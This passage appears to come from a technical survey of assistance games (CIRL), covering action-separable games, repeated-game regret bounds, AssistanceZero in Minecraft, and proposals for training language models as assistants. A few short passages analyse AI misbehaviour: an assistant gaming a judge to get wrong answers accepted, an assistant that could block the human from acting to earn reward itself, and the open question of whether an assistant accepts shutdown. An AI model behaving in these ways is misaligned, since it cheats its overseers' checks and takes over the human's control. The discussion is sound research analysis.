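A planner built for every possible CIRL game must handle the hardest ones. If a designer's problem has a simpler structure, a method that needs less computation may be enough, such as the rule for making suggestions that Fern and Tadepalli studied. Two papers from July 2026 give fast algorithms with proofs for games in which the human can teach, but under conditions that many assistants won't meet. Lazarski and Fisac identify games in which the human can reveal her goal with a single action, without losing any reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with one action per player, repeated many times with changing goals.

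### When nothing the human does can help

In the example of Lazarski and Fisac, a human and a robot take turns to build a shape from four blocks. She wants one of two shapes and doesn't care where it stands or which way it faces. Her first block therefore tells the robot nothing, and the robot puts the second block on top of it. The wide shape now needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Each player has one block left. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1:

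| Human's block | Robot's block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

A human who ignores the robot puts her block at the side if she wants the wide shape. If she wants the tall one, both placements are equally good, so she picks each half the time. Suppose a literal robot starts with belief b in the wide shape. After she places a block at the side, its belief becomes

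b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

If p is this new belief, a block at the side is worth 2p to the robot and a block on top is worth 2(1 − p). The robot therefore helps build the wide shape only if p is above ½, which requires b to be above 1/3.

At b = 0.2, p is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have added the side block, so she gets the tall shape whatever she does.

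Lazarski and Fisac call this limit on p an inference ceiling. The robot can't get past it by assuming that she is more rational, because the limit comes from the tall builder's indifference between two equally good moves. In general, suppose an action is one of the k best for the true goal and one of the m best for the only other goal, with k no larger than m. The ceiling is then

mb / (mb + k(1 − b)),

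and the robot can come to favour the true goal only if b is above k/(k + m). With k = 2, m = 3 and b = ½, this gives the 60 per cent that a literal assistant assigns to a sandwich after seeing bread in the cooking game.

The threshold depends on how the designer counts actions. Lazarski and Fisac treat all four sides of the stack as one placement because all four lead to equivalent structures. If the designer counted them separately in the robot's model, k would be 4 and m would be 5, and the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 4/9.

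The ceiling also applies to each action separately. If she could give ten independent signals of the same strength, the robot could recover from any prior above 1/1,025. The ceiling therefore matters most when the robot has to commit after seeing very little, as it does here.

### Four levels of reasoning about one block

The levels of reasoning described earlier remove the ceiling. Suppose b = 0.2 and the simulated literal robot, R1, has a rationality of 1. After a side placement, it responds at the side with probability 0.34 and on top with probability 0.66. After a placement on top, it responds at the side with probability 0.88. For H2, the human who teaches, each placement is then worth:

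| Her block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational H2 puts her block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. R3, the pragmatic robot, can therefore identify the shape from one placement, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot corrigible, meaning that the human can steer it to any goal. The game contains no order to stop, so this result doesn't show whether the robot would accept being switched off.

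The example only weakly demonstrates the need for inference. R3 puts its block at the side in both cases, because that completes the wide shape if the human placed her block at the side and the tall shape if she placed it on top. A robot that ignored the human's move and always put its last block at the side would do equally well, provided she knew it would do this.

R3 also relies on the human to cooperate. At b = 0.2, R3 averages 1.2 with a human who acts alone, while the literal robot averages 1.6. Milli and Dragan warn about this risk.

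### Why the theorem needs perfect rationality

H2 prefers one placement to the other only because she thinks the literal robot, R1, sometimes makes mistakes. If b is below 1/3 and R1 never errs, she gets the tall shape either way, so she has no reason to prefer either placement. Noise in R1 breaks the tie by giving her a small chance of a better result. Lazarski and Fisac show that her advantage from choosing the right signal shrinks exponentially as R1's rationality βᴿ grows, so her own rationality βᴴ must grow faster than this advantage shrinks. If R1 is almost random, βᴴ must grow faster than 1/βᴿ.

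The human therefore has to be extremely precise if the robot starts with a strong prior. With βᴿ = 1 and b = 0.2, R3 favours the wide shape after a side placement only if it assumes a βᴴ of at least about 2.7. At b = 0.01, this threshold rises to about 270, because a tall builder then gains only 0.017 by choosing the top. Changing βᴿ cannot lower the threshold below about 250.

Suppose the designer uses the theorem's perfectly rational limit, but the real human has a βᴴ of 10. She almost never makes a mistake that loses a whole point. But if she expects a literal robot and wants the tall shape, she still puts her block at the side about 46 per cent of the time, and R3 then builds the wrong shape. With b = 0.01, R3 builds the wrong shape in about 45 per cent of all games, while a literal robot that always builds the tall shape is wrong in 1 per cent.

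The result is very different if she knows how R3 will respond. A tall builder then loses 2 by choosing the side, so she will rarely do it. This is another reason to explain the code to people.

### Action-separable games

Lazarski and Fisac generalise the example with two conditions. Let V(s; θ) be the most the team could earn from state s if both players knew the goal θ, and let Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be what it could earn after a particular pair of actions. Let L(θ) be the set of human actions that H2 considers best for θ. The game is action-separable at a given state and belief if, in the limit of perfect rationality,

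- no action belongs to L(θ) for more than one goal, and
- for every action aᴴ in L(θ), some robot response gives Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = V(s; θ).

The first condition means that each goal has its own signals, and the second means that the signals are free.

They prove that R3 and H2 then form an optimal pair, so further levels of reasoning are unnecessary. After one signal the robot knows the goal, and because the signal was free, the team earns V(s; θ), as much as if both players had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can earn more. Since both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone.

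This also justifies the shortcut of valuing the future as if the robot will soon know the goal. That assumption is true in an action-separable game, though it is usually too optimistic in other games.

The algorithm checks both conditions and returns the signals:

1. Find the best actions of a human working alone, for every goal.
2. For each human action, compute the literal robot's belief, its noisy response and the resulting value to H2 under every goal.
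3. For each goal, collect the actions with the highest value. Stop and report failure if one of them already belongs to another goal.
4. Report failure if any signal makes the team earn less than V(s; θ).
5. Otherwise return the list. The robot looks up the human's action, reads off the goal and acts as if it had known it all along.

The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. With six goals and three actions per player, there are 54 combinations. This excludes the time needed to compute the values Q and V, which requires solving an ordinary MDP for each goal.

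The designer has to choose βᴿ for the second step, and a very high value can cause a false failure. At βᴿ = 20 and b = 0.01, the tall builder's two options differ by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to a tie. Lazarski and Fisac use βᴿ = 1 in their simulations.

### Which games pass the check

A designer can count actions and goals to show that many games are not action-separable. Each goal needs at least one signal of its own, so the human must have at least as many distinguishable actions as there are goals. In the cooking game with two ingredients, the human has three actions, so no version with four or more recipes can be action-separable, although the modified Bellman update solves some of these versions easily.

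Even with enough actions, this method can find a good code only if the task itself makes some action more natural for one goal than for another. In the game with the red and blue buttons, a human acting alone has no reason to prefer either button, so a literal robot learns nothing from her choice. Both buttons are then equally good for H2 whichever object she wants, and the check fails even though good codes exist.

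The office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how strict the second condition is. Suppose θ can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with equal probability. The human can then signal these goals by making two staples, one of each item or two paperclips, respectively, without losing any reward, so the game meets the condition. If the middle value is 0.49 instead, making one of each is still the best signal for it but loses 0.02 of a possible 51.02 in reward, so the game fails the condition.

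The designer can still use the signals in a case like this. By the same argument as in the theorem, if each goal has its own signals and none of them lowers the reward by more than c, the resulting pair's reward is within c of the optimum. Recording the size of the shortfall in step 4 is therefore more useful than recording only yes or no.

With the original range of θ from 0 to 1, the game fails the check because the person can't signal infinitely many goals with three actions. Most of those goals don't need separate signals. For example, the assistant should make 90 staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.2. A designer can merge goals that call for the same behaviour before running the check.

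Lazarski and Fisac leave two kinds of game to future work: those in which a signal only narrows down the possible goals, and those in which the human needs several steps to identify her goal to the robot. Five actions could in principle distinguish 25 goals in two steps, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

A game can also fail the check at the start and pass later. The block-building game fails before the first block, when the human has only one kind of placement for two goals, and passes once two blocks are in place. The delay does no harm because both shapes contain those two blocks. A robot might also steer the game towards states where goals are easier to tell apart. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning method that does this by weighing progress on the task against the information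 gained from the human's next action. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, both in simulation and on real robots, the method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives tested.

### One exchange, repeated many times

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the goals to overlap and the signals to be costly, but they shorten the game. In each of T rounds, the human sees a new goal and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of goals can be anything, provided it is fixed before play begins. The assistant sees the reward but never the goal.

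The paper measures success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward actually earned).

The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most if the players had used it in every round. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round approaches zero, so in the long run the players earn at least a fraction α of what that pair would have earned.

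Finding the best pair of policies is difficult because there are so many pairs. With N goals, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_Hᴺ × M_A^(M_H) of them. With ten goals and five actions for each player, that is 5¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. Pairing each assistant policy with the human's best response, as in the previous section, leaves only 5⁵ = 3,125 pairs to compare, but larger games still have far too many.

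### Where the 63 per cent comes from

An assistant policy is a list with one response for each human action. For example, a canteen customer has one of six dietary wishes and presses one of two buttons, and the assistant responds by serving one of three menus. Menu A meets wishes 1 to 3, menu B meets 4 to 6, and menu C meets 2 to 5. The customer presses whichever button brings a suitable menu, so a policy's value is the number of wishes that at least one of its menus meets.

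Adding menu A to an empty list satisfies three wishes, but adding it to a list that already contains menu C satisfies only one more. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and good approximate methods exist for maximising them. Picking the best single menu first would mean choosing C and ending with five wishes satisfied, although A and B together satisfy all six.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more careful method. They first let each button stand for a mixture of menus, which gives a smooth problem that a computer can solve efficiently. They then round each mixture at random to a single menu. Suppose one menu suits a wish, and each of five buttons gives that menu a share of one fifth. In the smooth problem, the wish is fully satisfied because the shares add up to 1. If the buttons are rounded independently, all five miss the menu with probability 0.8⁵, or 33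 per cent. With more buttons and smaller shares, this probability approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The method therefore keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the value on average, or about 63 per cent.

The canteen also shows why no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share for every game unless RP = NP. Choosing a menu for each button is the maximum coverage problem, in which the goal is to cover as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some choice covers every item from cases where every choice covers at most slightly more than 63 per cent. An efficient algorithm with a better guarantee would distinguish them. This limit holds even if every reward is 0 or 1 and the human's action serves only as a signal.

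A guarantee of 63 per cent is modest. In the office-supplies game, an expert human and an assistant that ignores her and always makes the mixed batch together average 51.5, which is 74 per cent of the best pair's 69.27. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but the proof doesn't ensure that it beats such a simple rule.

In small games, a designer can avoid the approximation. If the designer knows the reward function and how often each goal occurs, finding the best of the 3,125 policies takes about 156,000 reward calculations.

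### Learning without seeing the other player's plan

The two players also have to reach compatible policies separately. In the first version of the method, the human runs the joint algorithm on all past goals and plays her half of the resulting policy pair. For each human action, the assistant runs a separate learning algorithm that tries out responses and favours those that have earned more reward.

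This works if her policy changes rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that total regret is at most the sum of the joint algorithm's regret, the assistant's losses while it catches up with her changes, and a small allowance for bad luck. Ignoring logarithms, she changes policy about √T times and an assistant following p changes loses about √(Tp), so total regret is of order T^(3/4).

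In the second version, the players agree beforehand on a secret sequence of human actions. When the human's policy changes, she plays this sequence and then spells out the assistant's new policy in further actions. The assistant no longer has to discover the policy by trial and error, so regret falls to order T^(1/2), the best possible rate apart from logarithms. With a million rounds and five actions per player, each announcement takes 23 rounds. If the human changes policy about 5,000 times, which is roughly what the bound gives when constants and logarithms are ignored, announcements take up more than a tenth of the game.

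The full bounds also depend on the number of actions. For the first version, ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret is at most

M_H^(5/4) × M_A^(3/4) / T^(1/4) + M_H × M_A / T^(1/2).

With five actions each, the first term is 25/T^(1/4), so getting average regret below 0.1 takes about 4 × 10⁹ rounds, or more than 120 years at one round per second. The second version needs about 250,000 rounds by the same calculation. Including the logarithms raises these figures to roughly 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁰ rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and real learning could be much faster, but the proofs don't guarantee useful help within a realistic number of rounds.

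A more basic problem is that a person could not play the human's part, which requires solving an optimisation problem over all past goals and, in the second version, communicating in code. Two computer programs could play the game this way. The assistant's part is more practical, because the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives, and can use any learning algorithm that tracks changes at the best possible rate.

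### Goals that respond to the assistant

The guarantee also requires that the goals don't depend on the players' past actions. An appendix by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gives an example of what can happen when they do. There are three goals and two buttons, and the reward is 1 if the assistant names the right goal. The best fixed pair in hindsight ignores the rarest goal and earns at least 2/3 per round.

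An opponent who knows the players' methods and everything they have done so far can hold their chance of success to ½ in each round. To convey a goal more than half the time, the players need a button that the assistant usually interprets as that goal. Two buttons can do this for at most two of the three goals, so the opponent picks a remaining one. The players therefore lose at least 1/6 per round, however long they play. With five human actions and six goals, they lose at least 1/3 per round.

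These losses are relative to the full reward of the best pair. If they are measured against 63 per cent of that reward, the argument still works when the human has at least four actions, but the loss is much smaller, at about 0.027 per round with five actions.

People don't choose their goals to defeat an assistant, but they can still violate the condition, for example by wanting a different dish because the assistant made the same one yesterday. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, and a designer would have to test how much such reactions matter.

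### How far each game is from the original

| | Original CIRL game | Action-separable game | Repeated one-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Drawn once, then fixed | Drawn once, then fixed | New in each round |
| World state | Changes during play | Changes during play | None |
| Order of play | Both at once | Human first | Human first |
| Does the assistant see the reward? | No | No | Yes |
| Shared prior | Required | Required | Not required |
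| Human's part | Her half of an optimal pair | Perfectly rational teaching | Running a learning algorithm |
| Guarantee | An optimal pair exists | The computed pair is optimal | About 63 per cent of the best fixed pair, in the long run |

The action-separable game stays close to the original and only excludes goals that are hard to signal. The repeated game changes the problem itself by letting the assistant see rewards. In the original office-supplies game, an assistant that saw the reward for two staples, 2(1 − θ), would know θ immediately, and the human would have nothing to teach. In the repeated game, the assistant learns little about the next goal from a reward, but it does learn whether it responded well.

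Someone therefore has to supply that reward. A music player might use song skips, although these measure only part of what the listener wants. A household robot would probably have to ask for a rating after each task, which would bring back the problems of judging only visible results.

The repeated game also leaves out planning. An assistant that helps cook a meal has to choose actions that will still be useful several steps later, and because the goal stays the same, it can keep using what it learned from the human's early actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions with a fixed goal as an open extension of their work, along with games in which the assistant has its own private information.

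## Training an assistant when there are too many goals to list

The planning methods described so far all work from a list of possible goals. No list could include every house that someone might want to build in the video game Minecraft, so Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that predicts the goal from what the player does. Their method, AssistanceZero, handles far larger games than the exact planners can, but it has not been proven optimal.

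### The Minecraft building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each containing air or one of nine other types of block. At each step, the human and the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment because players have a limited reach and can't break air. The goal θ is a house that only the human can see. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

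Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks the players must place or break to turn the current state s into the house. Both players earn the amount by which this number falls:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct action earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a reward of -1, whichever player takes it. (The paper's formula has the subtraction reversed, which would reward mistakes.) The game ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps.

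The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked. The researchers scaled down those that were too big and held some out for testing. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the particular house, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human, which reduces the problem to an assistance POMDP. They then trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected. The assistant easily learned to build the target house when it could see it, but learned to build almost nothing when the target was hidden.

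A block with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so placing it increases the expected reward only if p is above 0.5. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so it soon learns not to build. Once it stops building, it no longer finds out which blocks would have been right. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the results of the human's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly.

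Several changes to PPO helped a little. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with a simulated human, using houses that were not in the training set. A human action is placing or breaking one block.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
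| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra signal for correct block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the human took 21 per cent fewer actions than when she built alone, and more of the house was completed. She took about 2.0 actions for each percentage point completed, compared with 2.8 alone.

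Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions means the two players no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may earn more reward by preventing the human from acting and taking the actions itself.

One proposed explanation for PPO's failure is that it has to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from the same noisy reward. But when the best PPO assistant was also trained to predict the house, the share of the house it built fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. Learning to predict was therefore not enough without a way to plan with the predictions. PPO and AssistanceZero also used different amounts of computation. In the published settings, PPO trained on about 4.9 million steps of play, while AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million and simulated 100 continuations at each step.

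### Planning with learned predictions

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move from the rules of the game. An assistant can't do this, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a goal it can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts both. Given the history h of the game so far, it outputs

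- a probability for each action the assistant could take, π(aᴿ | h);
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- for every location, the probability of each type of block in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human could take next.

The search then simulates many possible continuations:

1. Choose the assistant action with the highest value of Q(h, aᴿ) + c π(aᴿ | h) √N / (1 + n). Q is the action's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all actions together, and c sets how much the search explores.
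2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. Repeat from the new state until the search reaches a history it hasn't seen before. Add this history to the tree and use the network's estimate for the reward after that point.
5. Update Q for every action along the way.

In step 3, the search evaluates the human's action using the assistant's belief after it has seen the action, because the action is evidence about her goal. Suppose the assistant initially considers it equally likely that a location should hold stone or air, and she places stone there. Her action is worth 0 under the old belief. If seeing it raises the probability of stone to 95 per cent, it is worth 0.9 under the new one.

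During training, the simulator has access to the true house and records what the human does, so the network can learn to predict both directly. It also learns to choose the actions the search favoured and to estimate the rewards that followed. Its predictions tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from earlier predictions. Without memory, the assistant's share of the house fell to −0.6 per cent, meaning it did slightly more harm than good.

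The paper doesn't report the total computing time. Its settings imply about 820 million simulated continuations during training, but the finished assistant takes little computation to run. Without search, the network built 27.3 per cent of the house. Tests with search ran 20 simulations per step, roughly what one consumer graphics card can manage in real time.

The problem is easier than the number of possible goals makes it look. The network outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, and never assigns a probability to a whole house. These numbers are enough to estimate the value of placing the next block because the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each location.

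Predicting each location separately would not be enough in some games. Suppose a wall of two blocks is either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The network correctly gives each location a 50 per cent chance of stone. If the players earned a reward only for a complete, correct wall, multiplying these probabilities would put the chance of an all-stone wall at 25 per cent, when it is really 50. The cooking game has this all-or-nothing structure, so using AssistanceZero there would require a network that predicts whole recipes.

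### The simulated human

To build models of the human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games. In half of the games, an experienced player who couldn't see the goal acted as the assistant. They then compared eight models, of which four show the pattern:

| Model | Typical probability given to a real person's next action | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
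| Reward maximiser trained with PPO | 0.0005% | 99% |
| Reward maximiser trained with AlphaZero | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 15% | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search (piKL) | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The probabilities in the table are geometric means, calculated from the published prediction errors on the assumption that these use natural logarithms.

The reward maximisers build much faster than people and predict human actions badly. The imitators predict well but build too slowly, because their small errors accumulate. piKL searches for actions that earn reward but favours those to which the imitation model assigns high probability. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Overall, piKL produced the best assistants and the reward maximisers produced the worst, which is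 a reason not to train with the optimal human that the CIRL theorems assume.

The imitation models can reproduce recorded reactions to an assistant because they have a memory, which the paper's formal definition of the human's policy leaves out. But piKL plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so the simulated human never takes the assistant's belief into account, although the 2016 corollary allows an optimal human to do so. An assistant trained with piKL therefore has little chance to learn signals such as the cook's wait.

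The assistant can still learn from ordinary corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the rest. This can work even if the human isn't trying to teach, since someone working alone would also remove a block that didn't belong. The simplification also has an advantage, because a human who doesn't anticipate the assistant's inferences doesn't need to know its prior.

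### Comparison with imitation, and a study with people

Developers usually train language models first to predict text and then to imitate good answers, before any learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues built Minecraft versions of these two stages. For the first, they trained a network on 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's actions without seeing the goal. The network acts when it is confident about what the human would do next, much like code completion. For the second, they fine-tuned this network on the recordings of the experienced player.

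| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The completion rates are higher than in the earlier table because the simulated human here is piKL, which builds better than the imitation model used there.

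AssistanceZero had two advantages in this comparison. It trained with the same simulated human used in the test, and the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to make the best use of them. They did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, partly because evaluators would find it hard to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

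The study with people is therefore more important. Each of 16 participants built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants to balance out the effects of learning. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant they had.

Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). This is better evidence than the cooking pilot provided, because AssistanceZero had trained only with a simulated human and was tested with real people.

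The task still left out much of what makes real assistance difficult. Participants saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they always knew exactly what they wanted, and their goal never changed.

### What the assistant no longer guarantees

AssistanceZero looks for a best response to one fixed model of the human. No theorem bounds how far its result is from the exact best response, and even an exact best response to any fixed human model could fall short of an optimal pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the method performs well in experiments, and note that learning to play such games with a proof of optimality remained an open problem.

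The assistant's belief also only approximates what Bayes' rule would give. The network never gives any type of block a probability of zero, so it doesn't rule out any house completely. But it learned how to update its predictions from houses in the same collection as the test houses, so a designer who expects people to build bridges or castles should test those separately.

Training also gives little weight to the distant future. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a reward 90 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, and a game can last 1,500 steps. This probably matters little for placing blocks, where good actions are rewarded immediately, but it would matter more if an early mistake could ruin the whole project. The game also has no stop command, so learning from a broken block doesn't show that the assistant would accept being switched off.

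### Training language models this way

Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the same approach instead of RLHF to train language models. The actions would be messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play a user with a given task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For a coding assistant, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

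They argue that such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because it doesn't know the task at the start and its reward depends on the whole conversation. It would also gain less from deceiving the user, since the judge reads the task description and doesn't rely on the user's opinion.

This second argument depends on how good the judge is. Suppose an honest approach solves 60 per cent of the tasks, while another solves only 40 per cent but gets the judge to accept its answers 70 per cent of the time. Training would favour the second. Hidden tests are harder to game, but training on them rewards only what they measure. The proposal therefore moves the problem of partial observation from the user to the judge. Developers may find it easier to handle there, because they can give the judge more information and time than a user has.

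Training an assistant also requires realistic simulated users. Models trained as assistants may simulate users poorly, so *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains a model specifically to play the user. The model learns from real conversations with assistants to write the user's side, given a general statement of what the user wants. Like any model of humans fitted to recorded behavior, it may become inaccurate when the assistant changes.

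*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes closest to the proposed training. Its method removes details from a complete request, lets the assistant question a simulated user, and rewards it for the share of missing details that a judge finds in the result. If the result gets three of four missing details right, the reward is 0.75. Training fixes the number of questions at one per missing detail, as long as the user is patient enough to answer, so the assistant learns what to ask but not whether asking is worth the user's time.

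*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to decide what an existing language model should do, without training it. The paper states that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model suggest a few things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to each possible question and asks one only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

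For example, suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Responding immediately has an expected value of 0.5 and asking first has a value of 0.9, so REVOIR asks. If one meaning had a probability of 95 per cent, REVOIR would respond immediately. It would also respond immediately when the meanings were equally likely if the user could correct a wrong response and this reduced the value by only 0.1. She would need to correct it half the time, so the expected value would be 0.95.

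In a simulated kitchen with users who had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when given examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when they were allowed to reason for longer. All the users in these experiments were language models, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

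In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) also let the goals change during the conversation. Someone planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12 people and later add that it must be dairy-free. Their model therefore replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow or shrink. A language model proposes sets, compares them in pairs to see which fits the conversation better, and drops those that rarely win these comparisons.

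In a small test with multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison always found the correct answer when it was among the candidates, while asking the model directly for the most likely one succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, every method got only about a third of the questions right. As in the coffee experiment, better inference couldn't make up for a missing goal.

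In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants that only read the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. Language models simulated the users and gave the scores, although human ratings on a smaller set of examples agreed well with the models' scores. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or converges. Their results and those of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that explicit beliefs about the goal can improve an existing model, which is a weaker claim than saying assistance games can replace RLHF.

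### Helping without inferring the goal

In a rival approach, the assistant doesn't try to infer what the human wants. It tries to increase her empowerment, meaning her ability to influence what happens next. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for cases with many possible goals or no good list of them. The method favours actions that leave the person able to reach many different outcomes.

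*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. It measures effective empowerment,

E[Σ γᵗ I(aᴴₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)],

where s⁺ is a randomly chosen future state and I is mutual information, the amount that her action at step t reveals about that future state. Suppose someone stands between two locked doors and tries the left one or the right one equally often. She stays where she is either way, so her action reveals nothing about where she will be. If the assistant unlocks both doors, her action determines which room she enters, and the information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

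The paper proves that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the human's average reward over a long enough horizon. The proof assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable and that her possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states. This last assumption acts as a prior that the assistant never updates.

If a person's only goal is to reach her office and she always takes the left door to get there, her action is completely predictable. It therefore carries no information, and her effective empowerment is zero whether or not the door is locked. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment has no reason to unlock the door, although one that infers her goal would.

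Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to code completion. They argue that a programmer has little influence while she types predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop when she has a real choice to make. They train it on existing programs to write the longest continuation whose combined probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 95, 95, 95 and 50 per cent, the continuation ends after the third, because adding the fourth would reduce the combined probability from 86 to 43 per cent.

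In a double-blind study, 18 people each tried this assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the new assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the other model, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But it made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. These averages imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the new assistant and 21 from the other, so the improvement was mainly that the new assistant made fewer unwanted suggestions. Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems and didn't include an assistant that infers the programmer's goal.

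The Minecraft experiments come closer to such a comparison. The assistant that only predicted the builder's next actions followed a similar rule, acting when it was confident and otherwise holding back. It built 2.3 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent by working on parts that the human had not yet reached. Completing the obvious next step suits an editor, where a person reviews each suggestion and can easily ignore a bad one. An assistant that is meant to do a substantial share of the work has to form some idea of what the finished result should be.

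## Moving to continuous states, actions and goals

AssistanceZero chooses from a finite list of moves, and every location in its houses holds one of ten types of block. A robot arm, by contrast, can move in any direction at any speed, and the person it helps may want a cup put down anywhere on a table. The definition of a CIRL game still makes sense in this setting, but the exact planning methods no longer work.

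### What stops being finite

The modified Bellman update uses a vector of values, a table of beliefs and a maximum over the human's actions, all of which rely on finite sets.

With continuous goals, the α-vector becomes a function of θ. In the office-supplies example, it is the largest of the three team totals, 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. This function has three straight pieces, so a computer can store it exactly. But if the human could choose from a continuous range of batches, each batch would add a line, and the maximum of infinitely many lines can be a curve that no finite list of straight pieces describes exactly.

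The belief over goals becomes a probability density. Bayes' rule still multiplies it by the probability of the human's action, but the result has to be divided by an integral over all goals, which rarely has a simple formula. For every goal, the Boltzmann model also needs an integral over all the actions she could have taken.

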